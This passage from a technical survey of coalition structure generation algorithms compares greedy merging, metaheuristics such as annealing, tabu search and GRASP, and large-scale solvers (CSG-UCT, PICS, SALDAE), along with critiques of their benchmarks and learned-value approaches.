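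If C-Link kept merging up to the grand coalition, even at a loss, and returned the best structure it passed, it would find the 100 here but could still miss the optimum in other cases. Suppose there is a fourth agent, also worth 1 alone, and each pair that includes it is worth 1.9. {1,2,3} is still worth 100, and every other coalition of three or four agents is worth 2. C-Link first joins agent 4 to one of the others, because that merger loses the least value. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can then never form a coalition without agent 4. The best structure C-Link passes is the four singletons, worth 4, while the optimum is worth 101.

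Refining the merging rule cannot remove the problem entirely, because a complete run reads only n + (n − 1)² coalition values. For 1,000 agents, that is 999,001 values out of about 10^301, and by the adversary argument any unread coalition may be worth more than everything else. C-Link is also attractive when each value takes a long time to compute, because it reads so few of them.

In practice, C-Link did much better than these examples suggest. Farinelli and Bicego used integer programming software to find the optimum for problems small enough to solve exactly, then compared C-Link's results with it. The worst results were about 80% of the optimum on synthetic data and 98% on data about households buying energy collectively. C-Link also solved problems with thousands of agents within minutes.

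An upper limit on the optimum would bound how far a solution can be from optimal on a given instance. Farinelli, Bicego and Bistaffa (2017), in *A hierarchical clustering approach to large-scale near-optimal coalition formation with quality guarantees*, show that for certain characteristic functions a program can compute such a limit in polynomial time and memory. Group buying illustrates how this could work. Suppose a coalition's value is its discount minus a coordination cost, and merging coalitions never lowers the total of either. Then no structure can earn a larger discount than the grand coalition or have a lower total coordination cost than the singletons. The difference between that discount and that cost is an upper limit on the value of every structure, and computing it takes only n + 1 evaluations.

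### Accepting losses: simulated annealing

Both failures occur because the better structure is two moves away and the first move doesn't improve the total. Metaheuristics differ mainly in how they get past such a point.

Simulated annealing picks a random neighbouring structure and computes the change in value, Δ. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss with probability

exp(Δ/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. In the three-agent example, leaving the singletons means accepting Δ = −0.5. At T = 1 the probability is 61%, and at T = 0.1 it is 0.7%. Once two agents have merged, a second merger reaches 100. The usual schedule multiplies T by a constant α slightly below 1 after every step, so that the search wanders at first and then settles.

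In *Simulated Annealing for Coalition Formation*, Keinänen and Keinänen compared two kinds of move on problems with random coalition values. On 300 problems with ten agents, annealing that moved one agent at a time found the optimum in 298, while annealing that split and merged coalitions found it in 164. A likely reason is that splitting and merging offers fewer choices at each step. Ten agents in five pairs have 15 possible splits and mergers, but 40 ways to move an agent to another pair. Also, when values don't depend on coalition size, a merger usually lowers the total because it replaces two random values with one, whereas moving an agent from one pair to another replaces two values with two new ones.

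The success rate is less impressive than it looks. Keinänen and Keinänen counted the best of 11 runs, each of which could examine up to 100,000 structures, and ten agents can form only 115,975. Checking every structure would have guaranteed the optimum with about a tenth of the steps allowed across the 11 runs, although annealing often needed far fewer steps than the limit.

They also compared annealing with the anytime algorithms of Sandholm and colleagues, Larson and Sandholm, and Dang and Jennings on 100 problems with 20 agents. Annealing always found structures worth more than 9, while the anytime algorithms never found one worth 2. Hussin and Fatima's *Heuristic Methods for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* describes the experiment with every coalition's value between 0 and 1. If that is right, a structure with two coalitions can be worth at most 2, and the anytime algorithms had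 evidently not got past such structures when their time ran out. The structure of 20 singletons is worth 10 on average under this rule, so checking it alone would have closed most of the gap.

### Remembering: tabu search

Tabu search keeps a list of structures it has visited and moves to the best neighbour not on the list, even if that neighbour is worse than the current structure. From {3}, {1,2,4} in the four-agent example, the two best neighbours are also worth 145, and each has a neighbour worth 150. In the three-agent example, tabu search moves from a structure worth 3 to one worth 2.5, and then to one worth 100.

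Hussin and Fatima compared a version called TACOS with simulated annealing on problems with 25 agents and ten value distributions. They drew ten sets of values from each distribution and ran both methods ten times on each set, with about the same time for each method. TACOS had the better average on all ten distributions, though the two nearly tied on Normal, at 99.9% of the optimum. The table shows some of the results.

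| Distribution | TACOS steps | Annealing steps | Time for each | TACOS result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 150 | 0.03 s | 99.9% |
| Beta | 600 | 2,400 | 0.35 s | 99.9% |
| Uniform, multiplied by size | 750 | 3,000 | 0.4 s | 98.7% |
| Modified Uniform | 100,000 | 200,000 | 55 s | among the two lowest |
| Modified Normal | 100,000 | 200,000 | 55 s | among the two lowest |

The comparison is not a fair test of annealing, because the temperature started at 1 and fell by 1% at every step, whatever the distribution. After 1,000 steps it was about 0.00004. With 200,000 steps, annealing therefore spent over 99% of its time accepting practically no losses. Under Modified Uniform, where a single coalition of ten agents can be worth over 100, a temperature of 1 was low from the start. TACOS, by contrast, jumps to a new random structure whenever its best neighbour is already on the list. Part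 of its advantage may come from these restarts and not from the memory itself. (The published pseudocode for annealing also accepts every loss, but the text describes the usual rule, so this is probably a slip.)

Percentages close to 100 should also be compared with what random guessing would achieve. When each coalition's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplied by its size, no structure of 25 agents can be worth more than 25. About one in 3,000 random divisions into groups of 12 and 13 is worth at least 98.7% of that. TACOS could examine up to 25 structures at each of its 750 steps, so random guessing would probably have done as well. Under the Normal distribution, as Hussin and Fatima define it, a random structure is already worth about 90% of the optimum. The Modified distributions, which add random bonuses, are a better test of a search method, and both methods did worst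 on them.

Di Mauro and colleagues had expected the opposite: that multiplying values by coalition size would make problems very hard, because the optimum may then lie among the most numerous kinds of structure. But a region with many structures can also contain many good ones, and a heuristic needs to find only one. Hussin and Fatima allotted TACOS 10,000 steps for plain uniform values and only 750 when they multiplied the values by size.

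Hussin and Fatima also tested games in which a coalition's value depends on how the outsiders are grouped. TACOS reached between 80% and 100% of the optimum in these tests, which used only nine agents. They drew each coalition's value afresh for every structure, so finding a good structure did not help predict the values of its neighbours, except through the coalition sizes. They had to check every structure to know the optimum, which is feasible with nine agents.

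### Recombining: genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of coalition structures, selects the better ones and combines pairs of them into new structures. This approach suits the problem because V(CS) is a sum of coalition values, so a valuable coalition adds the same amount when the algorithm copies it whole into another structure. Combining two structures is difficult because the result must contain every agent exactly once.

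A genetic algorithm can represent a coalition structure as a sequence of agents with dividers between the coalitions. If one parent has the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other 3, 1, 4, 2, joining the first half of one to the second half of the other gives 1, 2, 4, 2, which repeats agent 2 and omits agent 3. *Heuristic Methods for Coalition Structure Generation* (Hussin, 2017) explains that Sen and Dutta, who introduced genetic algorithms for this problem in 2000, avoided this with edge recombination. This method records which agents are next to each other in either parent, then builds the child by moving from each agent to a recorded neighbour that isn't in the child yet. Each agent appears exactly once, and agents who were side by side tend to stay together.

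Giving each agent a group label instead always produces a valid structure, but different labelings can describe the same structure. The labels 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 1, 1 both mean {1,2}, {3,4}. Joining the first half of one to the second half of the other gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is the grand coalition, even though both parents describe the same pair of groups. Sequences have the same redundancy. Thirty agents in ten groups of three have about 2 × 10^14 orderings that all describe one structure, and a program may not detect that two parents are the same.

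Sen and Dutta reported good results, but they tested their algorithm on coalition values that followed a strong pattern. Hussin explains that coalitions of the wrong size scored badly, so the algorithm quickly found the right sizes and could use the rest of its time to choose the members. Values without such a pattern would guide the search much less.

### Starting again: GRASP

GRASP, short for greedy randomized adaptive search procedure, builds many solutions with a partly random greedy rule and improves each by local search. *GRASP for the Coalition Structure Formation Problem* (Di Mauro, Basile and colleagues, 2010) applies this method to coalitions. To extend a partial coalition structure, the algorithm ranks every way of adding an unassigned agent, either alone or to an existing coalition, by its effect on the total value. It then picks at random from the top x% of the list. Increasing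 x makes the attempts more varied but less greedy.

In the four-agent example, the greediest version first adds agent 4 alone (+45) and then agent 2 alone (+40). The next best moves, adding agent 1 or agent 3 to agent 4's coalition, tie at +35. If it chooses agent 1, it finishes with {2}, {3}, {1,4}, worth 145. The local search then moves agent 4 from agent 1's coalition to agent 3's and reaches 150.

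Rahwan and colleagues describe GRASP as running its local search after each agent is added, while Hussin describes the search as running on finished coalition structures. Rahwan and colleagues judged GRASP the best metaheuristic for the problem as of 2015. Solvers such as PICS and SALDAE, and methods based on Monte Carlo tree search, came later.

In 2011, Di Mauro and colleagues added path-relinking, which takes two good structures and examines those on a path between them. The idea is that good structures often share features, so a better one may lie between them. For example, the structures {2}, {3}, {1,4} and {1}, {2,3,4} are each worth 145. Moving agent 4 to agent 3 turns the first into {1}, {2}, {3,4}, which is worth 150, and adding agent 2 to that pair then produces the second.

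### Convergence in the limit

There is one theoretical guarantee for this family of methods: simulated annealing converges to the optimum if it cools slowly enough. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 exactly how slowly. Define the depth of a local optimum as the smallest drop below its value that the search must accept on the way to something better. Let d be the largest depth of any local optimum that is not a best structure. If every move can be undone and the temperature T_t at step t falls steadily to zero, the probability of being at an optimal structure approaches 1 exactly when

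Σ exp(−d/T_t), over all steps t, is infinite.

Each term is the probability of accepting a drop of d at that step, so the condition means that the search continues to have chances to escape, however long it runs. The schedule T_t = c/ln(t + 1) satisfies the condition whenever c is at least d, because the terms are (t + 1)^(−d/c), whose sum is then infinite.

The usual schedule, which multiplies the temperature by a constant at each step, doesn't satisfy this condition. With Hussin and Fatima's settings, the acceptance probabilities for a drop of 5 add up to about 0.12 over an infinite run. If a search starts at a local optimum that it can leave only by accepting such a drop in a single move, it has at least an 88% chance of staying there forever.

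Logarithmic cooling keeps the guarantee but is far too slow. Twenty agents have 5.2 × 10^13 structures, and after that many steps the temperature is still about c/32. At that temperature the search accepts a loss of c/10 about 4% of the time, so it would still be moving among inferior structures. A program that lists every structure would by then have found the best one and proved it optimal. For arbitrary values, nobody knows d in advance, so choosing c safely means making it very large, which slows the cooling further.

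Convergence in the limit is also a weak property. A program that draws coalition structures at random and keeps the best one will find the optimum with probability 1 if it runs forever. Neither method can confirm that it has found the optimum, so neither gives a finite bound β when the user stops it.

A bound has to be calculated separately. For 27 agents, Hussin compared the heuristics with an upper limit on the optimum rather than the optimum itself, and the same comparison gives a value of β for any heuristic's result. If coalition values are arbitrary, however, finding a valid limit still requires reading almost the whole table of values.

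## Solvers for hundreds or thousands of agents

A thousand agents can form about 10^301 coalitions, so no program can store or even list their values. Solvers for problems of this size compute a coalition's value when they first need it and store it for reuse. CSG-UCT, PICS and SALDAE, published between 2020 and 2025, all work this way. A user can stop any of them early and get the best structure found so far, but none provides a bound β.

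### CSG-UCT

Wu and Ramchurn, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Scalable Coalition Formation* (2020), adapted a method best known from programs that play Go. The search tree has the singletons at its root, and each branch merges two coalitions. One iteration has four steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a structure that is not yet in the tree.
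2. It adds that structure to the tree.
3. From there it makes the best available merger again and again, even at a loss, until it reaches the grand coalition. It notes the most valuable structure it passed.
4. It passes this value back up the tree, so that every structure on the route records the best value found below it.

The score of a child is

best value found below it + c · √(log N / N′),

where N counts the visits to the current structure and N′ the visits to the child. The second term favours children that the program has rarely tried. The constant c has to suit the scale of the values. If someone multiplies every coalition value by 100 and leaves c unchanged, the program almost stops exploring.

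In an example in the previous section, greedy merging missed the coalition {1,2,3}, worth 100, because the first merger that lost the least value always involved agent 4. CSG-UCT tries a different first merger in each of its first six iterations. Only three of the six involve agent 4, so by the fourth iteration it has tried merging two of the other agents first, and the next merger gives the optimum of 101.

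The number of possible first mergers grows from 190 for 20 agents to 499,500 for 1,000. The usual form of the rule tries every child once before repeating any, so with 15 or more agents, a search of 100 iterations never gets past the first level of the tree. It amounts to 100 runs of greedy merging, each with a different first step.

Wu and Ramchurn tested CSG-UCT with runs of 100 and 100,000 iterations. For up to 20 agents, where they could compute the optimum, the longer runs came close to it on all six value distributions, while C-Link, the greedy merging method, reached about 90% of it. Under the NDCS distribution, CSG-UCT found the optimum within 68 iterations for 4 to 13 agents. In larger tests, with up to 500 agents, 100 iterations of CSG-UCT beat both C-Link and GRASP.

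Wu and Ramchurn also prove that CSG-UCT finds the optimum once it has added every coalition structure to the tree, which takes at least as long as listing them all. It can take far longer if the program stores a separate copy of a structure for each order of mergers that leads to it. With 20 agents, there are 5.6 × 10^29 orders of mergers from the singletons to the grand coalition. Wu and Ramchurn suggest storing each structure only once.

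### PICS

PICS searches one size pattern at a time and writes each structure as a list of coalition numbers, one per agent. For the pattern 1, 1, 2, coalitions 0 and 1 are the singletons and coalition 2 is the pair. In the four-agent example, the list 0, 2, 2, 1 represents the structure {1}, {2,3}, {4}, which is worth 130. Swapping the numbers of agents 2 and 4 gives 0, 1, 2, 2, which is the optimal structure, {1}, {2}, {3,4}. A swap never changes the coalition sizes, so the program stays within the pattern.

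In *Parallel Index-Based Search Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues describe PICS as starting from lists that place the members of each coalition next to each other, with the coalitions in various orders. PICS then swaps each number in a list with each of the others. The coalition values do not affect these steps, so PICS samples the structures systematically without using the good ones to guide its search.

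One run of the procedure covers fewer than 1,000 of the 1.2 × 10^18 ways to divide 30 agents into ten groups of three. To reach others, PICS runs several processes in parallel, each with the agents in a different random order. With 20 to 26 agents, one process did better than CSG-UCT, 20 processes did better still, and 500 found optimal structures. A run that covers only part of the structures can't prove that its answer is optimal, although Taguelmimt and colleagues call PICS exact. With 1,000 agents, even the number of size patterns is 2.4 × 10^31.

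FACS used the same representation earlier. In *FACS* (2021), Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues report that with 25 agents under the Normal distribution, the exact solver ODP-IP took 75.9 times as long to finish as FACS took to reach a 99% solution. (They give FACS's time as 0.013% of ODP-IP's, but it is 1.3%.) ODP-IP's time includes finding the optimum and proving it, so the two times are for different tasks.

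### SALDAE

*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, which searches for a path through the coalition structure graph, where each step splits one coalition or merges two. SALDAE keeps a list of structures, called OPEN, sorted by value. It takes the most valuable structure from the list, generates some of its neighbours and adds the good ones, even if they are worth slightly less than the best structure so far.

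In the four-agent example, a greedy search from the grand coalition can get stuck at {3}, {1,2,4}, which ties with {1}, {2,3,4} as the best first split. SALDAE may also pick {3}, {1,2,4} first, but it keeps {1}, {2,3,4} in OPEN and finds the optimum when it expands that split.

A grand coalition of 1,000 agents can be split in two in about 5 × 10^300 ways, so SALDAE generates neighbours at random, in batches. It accepts a batch if one of the structures beats a threshold, which starts at the value of the best structure so far. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold halfway towards the value of the best neighbour it has generated and generates another batch. If the threshold is 100 and the best neighbour is worth 96, a structure in the next batch only has to be worth more than 98.

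Whenever SALDAE finds a new best structure, it also builds a path from the previous best to the new one and evaluates everything on the way. Di Mauro and colleagues had added a similar step to GRASP in 2011. Taguelmimt and colleagues tried three kinds of path:

- split everything into singletons, then merge
- merge everything into the grand coalition, then split
- split or merge until the coalition sizes match, then swap agents

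Taguelmimt and colleagues chose the path that splits every coalition into single agents and then merges them into the target structure. This path can be much longer than necessary. Going from the grand coalition to {3}, {1,2,4} takes three splits and two mergers this way, when a single split would do. They state that such a path has at most n − 1 moves, but that limit applies only to the shorter of the two routes described in the previous section. Between two structures of 1,000 agents with ten coalitions each, the path through the singletons takes 1,980 moves, and most of the structures along it resemble neither the starting structure nor the target.

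The detour can still be useful, since in the four-agent example three of the 18 ways to split the grand coalition into singletons pass through the optimum.

When OPEN is empty, SALDAE continues the search from one of two other lists. It first uses SUBSTITUTE, which holds the structures from the paths. If SUBSTITUTE is empty too, it uses RESERVE, which holds structures worth less than 99.5% of the best one.

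SALDAE runs several parallel searches, called search agents, each with its own three lists. One search agent starts at the grand coalition, another at the singletons, and the rest at random structures. If two agents generate the same structure, the one that ranks it higher in its list keeps it, and the other drops it. The idea comes from multi-agent path finding, the problem of routing warehouse robots so that they don't collide.

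### Tests with a known optimum

Taguelmimt and colleagues compared SALDAE, PICS and CSG-UCT on problems with 4 to 20 agents, using ODP-IP to find the optimum. The table shows how often each solver found the optimum in 2,000 runs per distribution.

| Distribution | SALDAE | PICS | CSG-UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 100% | 87% | 1% |
| Exponential | 91% | 7% | 5% |
| Uniform | 79% | 8% | 5% |
| Beta | 74% | 25% | 26% |
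| Agent-based Normal | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| Normal | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten distributions | 66% | 17% | 6% |

SALDAE was clearly the best of the three, but the size of its lead depends on the test setup. SALDAE used ten processor cores, PICS used 20, and CSG-UCT used one. An appendix therefore repeats the comparison with a single search agent on one core, and SALDAE still found better structures than the other two. That comparison reports solution quality, so the 91% figure for Exponential still comes from the ten-core runs.

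CSG-UCT was also limited to 100 iterations, although Wu and Ramchurn's near-optimal results came from runs of 100,000. Its success rates look too low even for that limit. With four agents, CSG-UCT must find the optimum within six iterations, because by then it has tried every structure with three coalitions and taken the best merger from each, which means it has reached the best structure with two. If the runs had covered all 17 sizes equally, solving the four-agent problems alone would have given it a success rate of 5.9%. It scored less than that on eight of the ten distributions.

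Either most of the runs used larger problems, or CSG-UCT stopped after only a few iterations. According to the paper's main text, every solver stopped when ODP-IP found the optimum, which takes almost no time for four agents. But according to the appendix, only SALDAE stopped then, and the other solvers ran to the end.

Taguelmimt and colleagues attribute part of SALDAE's success to the paths it builds between good structures. Their results don't isolate this effect, because every version they compared builds some kind of path. The kind of path made little difference. On average, the three versions found the optimum in 63.5% to 65.9% of runs.

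At these sizes, SALDAE is unnecessary because ODP-IP has found the optimum by the time SALDAE stops. The tests are useful only as evidence of how SALDAE might perform on larger problems.

### The gain rate

For 30 to 2,000 agents, Taguelmimt and colleagues gave every solver the same time limit and compared the results by their gain rate. They define it as the solver's value relative to the singletons, divided by the best such ratio that any competing solver achieved:

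gain rate = (V(solver) / V(singletons)) / (V(best solver) / V(singletons)).

Invented numbers show how little this reveals about quality. Suppose the singletons are worth 1,000 and the optimum is 4,000.

| Structure | Value | Gain rate | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 1,200 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Solver B | 1,140 | 0.95 | 28.5% |
| Singletons | 1,000 | 0.83 | 25% |

The best solver on each problem gets a gain rate of 1, however far it is from the optimum. Solver A gets this score with less than a third of the optimal value. The name "gain rate" is also misleading, because the value of the singletons (each agent on its own) cancels out of the formula, leaving V(solver) / V(best solver). Solver B improved on the singletons by 140 and solver A by 200, so B achieved 70% of A's gain, yet its gain rate is 0.95. A program that leaves every agent on its own scores 0.83.

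Wu and Ramchurn instead report the difference between a solver's value and that of the singletons. This measures the gain, but not how much more was possible.

Gain rates from different papers are not comparable, because adding a stronger solver lowers every other solver's score. The FACS paper uses the same kind of ratio for 30 agents and calls it solution quality. Its figures of over 99% after about ten milliseconds are relative to the better of FACS and CSG-UCT, not to the optimum.

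By this measure, SALDAE did best in most of the large tests, with its clearest leads on the Gamma, Exponential, Normal, disaster response and electric vehicle problems. PICS matched it on Beta and Uniform. These results are good evidence that SALDAE finds better structures than its rivals in the same time, but they don't show how close those structures are to optimal.

### What random values can show

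The formula that generates the values can make a benchmark much easier than its size suggests. Under Uniform, a few thousand random divisions into two halves are enough to come close to the highest possible value. The previous section showed this for 25 agents, and the odds are the same for 1,000.

Wu and Ramchurn define Normal so that a coalition is worth 10 per member plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every structure of 100 agents is therefore worth about 1,000. An estimate from the number of structures suggests that even the optimum is less than 2% higher, so leaving every agent on its own would have a gain rate of at least 98%. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024), in a shorter paper with the same title as the 2025 one, chart the gain rates for Normal on an axis that runs only from about 96% to 100%. If they used this definition, leaving every agent on its own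 would have scored near the top of the chart.

The disaster response benchmark sounds more realistic. Wu and Ramchurn give each responder a random ability as medic, firefighter, soldier and transporter. There are four kinds of target, and each requires some of these roles. For each kind, they add up the team members' abilities in the required roles and multiply the sum by a random number between 0 and 1. A team's value is the total over the four kinds of target.

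A sum doesn't reward balance, however, so in this model a team of four medics can be worth as much as one with all four roles. Without the random numbers, every division of the responders would have the same total. The solvers are therefore searching for divisions that happened to get favorable random numbers, and the test is weak evidence of whether they can put together a good rescue team.

The best solver also depends on the distribution. Roucairol, Arjonilla and colleagues, in *Lazy Nested Monte Carlo Search for Coalition Structure Generation* (2024), compared 11 methods on 100 agents, with one core and 100 seconds each. One method builds coalitions by random choices, finishing each before starting the next. Another starts from a random structure and moves single agents as long as the total rises. The first method won all 100 of their direct comparisons under Uniform and lost all 100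 under Normal.

CSG-UCT came second under three of the four distributions, behind a method that also merges greedily but searches the early choices differently. It did much worse under the fourth, Uniform. Roucairol and colleagues conclude that most of the standard distributions favour greedy merging, question whether they are worth using, and call for coalition values from real problems.

### From 20 agents to 1,000

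With 20 agents there are about a million coalitions, and a fast program can read all their values in about a second, so the remaining difficulty is combining the coalitions into the best structure. With 1,000 agents, reading a billion values covers almost none of them, and the coalitions in the optimal structure are almost certainly among those left unread. Good results with 20 agents therefore don't show that a solver can find good coalitions when it can read only a tiny fraction of the values.

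In *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021) tested methods on a related problem in which each coalition also receives a task. They used 1,000 agents and 50 tasks, and drew every value independently. For comparison, they calculated an expected optimum from the distribution, defined as the value that only about one of all the possible solutions should reach. With uniformly distributed values, their best method came within 0.5% of the expected optimum in seconds. With normally distributed values of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the best methods reached about 65, compared with an expected optimum of 112.5.

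A better search method could not have closed most of that gap. To reach 112.5, the 50 coalitions would have to be worth 2.25 on average, which is 12.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one coalition in 10^35 is worth that much. Since the values are independent, a program cannot use the ones it has read to predict the next. The highest of a billion values is typically about 1.6, so a program that has read that many can hardly get beyond 50 × 1.6 = 80.

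The values of real coalitions are rarely independent. If a freight company gains by working with one neighbour, it will probably gain by working with another on the same route. A solver that improves good structures step by step can use such patterns, so it might do better on real problems than on these benchmarks. It might also do worse, for instance if a team is worthless until its last specialist joins. The published results don't show which is true. Präntare and colleagues know of only one set of real data for their problem, and a non-disclosure agreement keeps it from other researchers.

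### Better tests

One remedy is to build large problems around a known optimum. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* attempts this with hidden template coalitions. A coalition earns a fixed amount for each template it contains, plus random noise, and the paper treats the templates as the optimal structure. But the grand coalition of all agents contains every template, so it is worth just as much apart from the noise. A solver could therefore pass the test without finding any template.

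A researcher can build a test problem with a known optimal structure by choosing the structure first and assigning each agent a number. Each coalition in the chosen structure is worth the sum of its members' numbers, and every other coalition is worth a random amount less than its members' sum. No structure can then be worth more than the sum of all agents' numbers, and the chosen structure reaches that maximum. This works for any number of agents because a program can generate each coalition's value when a solver needs it.

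The other values need to contain some clue to the hidden coalitions, such as a smaller deduction for coalitions that share many members with one of them. Otherwise a solver could find the hidden coalitions only by luck. These problems also have an exact linear relaxation by design, so they would make solvers based on column generation look better than they are.

When the optimum is unknown, a solver's result can be compared with an upper limit on the optimum instead. For the disaster response benchmark, one such limit is the sum of the responders' abilities over all targets and required roles, which can be computed without any search. It is about twice the value of an average structure. For pairwise values, column generation gave limits within 1% of the optimum for up to 45 agents.

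Pusalkar and Adams (2026), in *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation*, could measure solution quality with up to 10,000 robots because their values come from tasks with stated requirements. A task that needs s units of a capability and receives c has value c·e^(1 − c/s), which reaches its maximum of s when c = s. The total number of units required is therefore an upper limit on the total value. Their algorithm found optimal assignments for 10,000 robots in under two hours. It relies on there being only a few types of robot, so that one leader per type can decide for the others of that type, and it would not work for arbitrary values.

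A fair comparison also needs equal limits on computation. A solver that uses more cores has an advantage even under the same time limit, and in many applications the number of coalition values a solver reads matters more than time or cores. With 1,000 agents, C-Link reads at most about a million values, while 100 iterations of CSG-UCT can read about 50 million. If each value takes a second to compute, C-Link would need up to about 12 days for its values and CSG-UCT up to about 19 months.

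## Learned values and learned policies

The solvers in the previous section start every problem from scratch. A ridesharing company, however, solves a similar problem every few minutes, and a trained model can reuse what these problems have in common. A model can learn four different things:

- the value of a coalition, so that a solver can work with predictions instead of true values
- a policy that builds a coalition structure step by step
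- which coalitions are worth considering, so that an exact solver can choose from a shorter list
- each agent's own choice of which coalition to join, without a central solver

### Predicting coalition values

Suppose every predicted coalition value v̂(C) is within ε of the true value, and an exact solver returns the structure CS with the highest predicted total V̂(CS). As with the assumed values discussed earlier, the true total of CS is below that of the true optimum, CS*, by at most ε for each coalition in CS plus ε for each coalition in CS*. With n agents, neither structure has more than n coalitions, so the loss is at most 2nε. For 20 agents and errors of up to 1, this bound is 40.

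The worst-case loss is actually slightly smaller, at most 1.5nε. A coalition in both structures has the same error in both, so that error cancels out. Two structures that share no coalition have at most 1.5n coalitions between them, because no agent can be alone in both.

In the four-agent example, errors below 1 in the estimated coalition values always lead to the optimum, worth 150. The next-best partition, {3}, {1,2,4}, is worth 145. The two partitions have five coalitions in total and none in common, so errors below 1 add up to less than the gap of 5.

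Tests of a trained model usually report its average error, but a low average error doesn't rule out a large loss of value. With 20 agents, predicting a value of 1,000 for one worthless coalition adds less than 0.001 to the average error over all coalitions. If the true values are small compared with 1,000, an exact solver will choose that coalition.

Ordinary prediction errors also cause trouble, because a solver that picks the highest predicted total tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose a solver compares the 92,378 ways to divide 20 agents into two coalitions of ten, and each coalition's predicted value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One division is worth 3 more than each of the others, which are all equal. The highest predicted total among the others is typically about 6 too high, so the solver picks the best division less than 2% of the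 time. The pairwise approximation in the four-agent example failed for a similar reason, because it overestimated the value of {1,3,4}.

This gap between predicting and optimizing exists even for well-behaved functions. A coverage function measures how much a group covers, such as the number of households within range of a set of radio masts. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) cites proofs that a program can learn these functions very accurately from samples. If the program can query the value of any group, it can also find a group of limited size that covers at least 63% of the maximum. But samples alone are not enough for a good approximation in general, because the good and bad parts of some coverage functions look the same in the samples. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) similarly warns that when choosing whom to target in a social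 network, the model's best choice may be poor in reality even if the learned connection strengths are almost exact. These results concern choosing one group, but dividing agents into several involves the same kind of maximization.

A solver can catch some of the errors by looking up the true values of the coalitions it has chosen, which takes at most n queries. It can then correct any overestimates and search again. This doesn't reveal good coalitions that the model has underestimated. But if the predictions are never too low, the process ends with a proven optimum. Once the predictions for the chosen structure are exact,

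V(CS) = V̂(CS) ≥ V̂(CS*) ≥ V(CS*).

The upper bounds in branch and bound work the same way. An ordinary trained model overestimates some values and underestimates others, so it doesn't provide this proof.

### Learning from past results

By the adversary argument, nobody can predict arbitrary values without reading them, so a learning method has to assume something about v. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation*, assumes that only K of m candidate coalitions contribute anything. The data come from T past episodes, each with a noisy total for the coalitions active at the time:

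Y_t = Σ X_tj · θ_j + noise, summed over the candidates j.

Here θ_j is the contribution of coalition j, and X_tj records whether it was active in episode t. One of the paper's two methods repeatedly picks the coalition whose activity best matches the part of the totals not yet explained. After each pick, it re-estimates the contributions of all coalitions picked so far. Majumdar proves that a number of episodes proportional to K log m is enough to identify all K coalitions with high probability. An exact solver can then find the optimum using only those coalitions.

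The number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it. But the conditions are demanding. If two coalitions are always active together, the data show only their sum, so the proof limits how closely the activity of any two candidates can match. With K = 5, their correlation must be below 1/9. Each candidate must also be active in at least a fixed share of the episodes. If at most ten coalitions are active in any episode and each candidate is active in at least 1% of episodes, there can be at most 1,000 candidates. The method can therefore identify the best coalition only among those that agents have often tried.

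The other method adds a penalty for large contributions, which pushes most of the estimates to zero. Its guaranteed limit on the loss is proportional to K·√(log m/T), so halving the limit takes four times as many episodes. The guarantee applies to the chosen structure because the proof limits the sum of the errors over all candidates, and a small average error would not be enough to ensure this.

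### Building coalitions with an attention model

A policy can learn directly which agents to put together, without predicting values. In *An Attention Model for the Formation of Collectives in Real-World Domains*, Fenoy, Bistaffa and Farinelli (2022) do this with a neural network that adds one agent at a time to a coalition.

The network receives a few features of each agent, such as a commuter's origin and destination. Its first part, the encoder, turns these features into a list of numbers for each agent. It uses attention, a technique that lets each agent's numbers depend on those of the other agents, with more weight on the relevant ones. The second part, the decoder, averages the numbers of the agents already in the coalition and compares the result with every agent's numbers. This gives agent i a score u_i, which determines the probability that it joins next:

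π_i = exp(γ · tanh u_i) / Σ exp(γ · tanh u_j), summed over all agents j.

The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the constant γ limits how strongly the network can favour one agent over another.

The network has no correct answers to copy during training. It builds coalitions, receives their values and adjusts its parameters θ to make good coalitions more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the particular method is called policy gradient. The update moves θ in the direction

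E[ (f(S) − b) · ∇ log π(S) ] + τ · ∇H(π),

where f(S) is the value of the coalition S that the network has built, π(S) is the probability of building it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The baseline b is the value of the coalition that the best earlier version of the network builds for the same problem. Suppose the network builds {3,4}, worth 80, and the earlier version builds {1,2}, worth 50. The difference is +30, so the update makes {3,4} more likely. With the results reversed, it would make {1,2} less likely.

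The first term comes from the expected value, Σ π(S) · f(S). Since ∇π(S) = π(S) · ∇ log π(S), the gradient of the expected value is the average of f(S) · ∇ log π(S) over the coalitions the network builds. Subtracting b doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

The second term rewards entropy, H, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many choices. The constant τ sets the weight of this term. Without variety, the network might propose many valuable coalitions that all contain the same agent, and a structure could include only one of them.

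A program could build a whole coalition structure by repeating this process with the remaining agents and using the total value as the reward. Like any greedy construction, it could not reverse a poor early choice. Fenoy and colleagues instead use the network to generate tens of thousands of coalitions, which may overlap. Integer programming software then chooses the best combination that uses each agent at most once.

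### Shared rides and student teams

Fenoy and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with real data. In the first, commuters share cars that hold up to five people, and the value of a group combines service quality with environmental benefits. There are 2.4 million possible groups for 50 commuters, 79 million for 100 and 2.6 billion for 200. In the second, a school divides students into teams with a good mix of skills, personalities and genders. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the team values, which favours a balanced set of teams over a few excellent ones.

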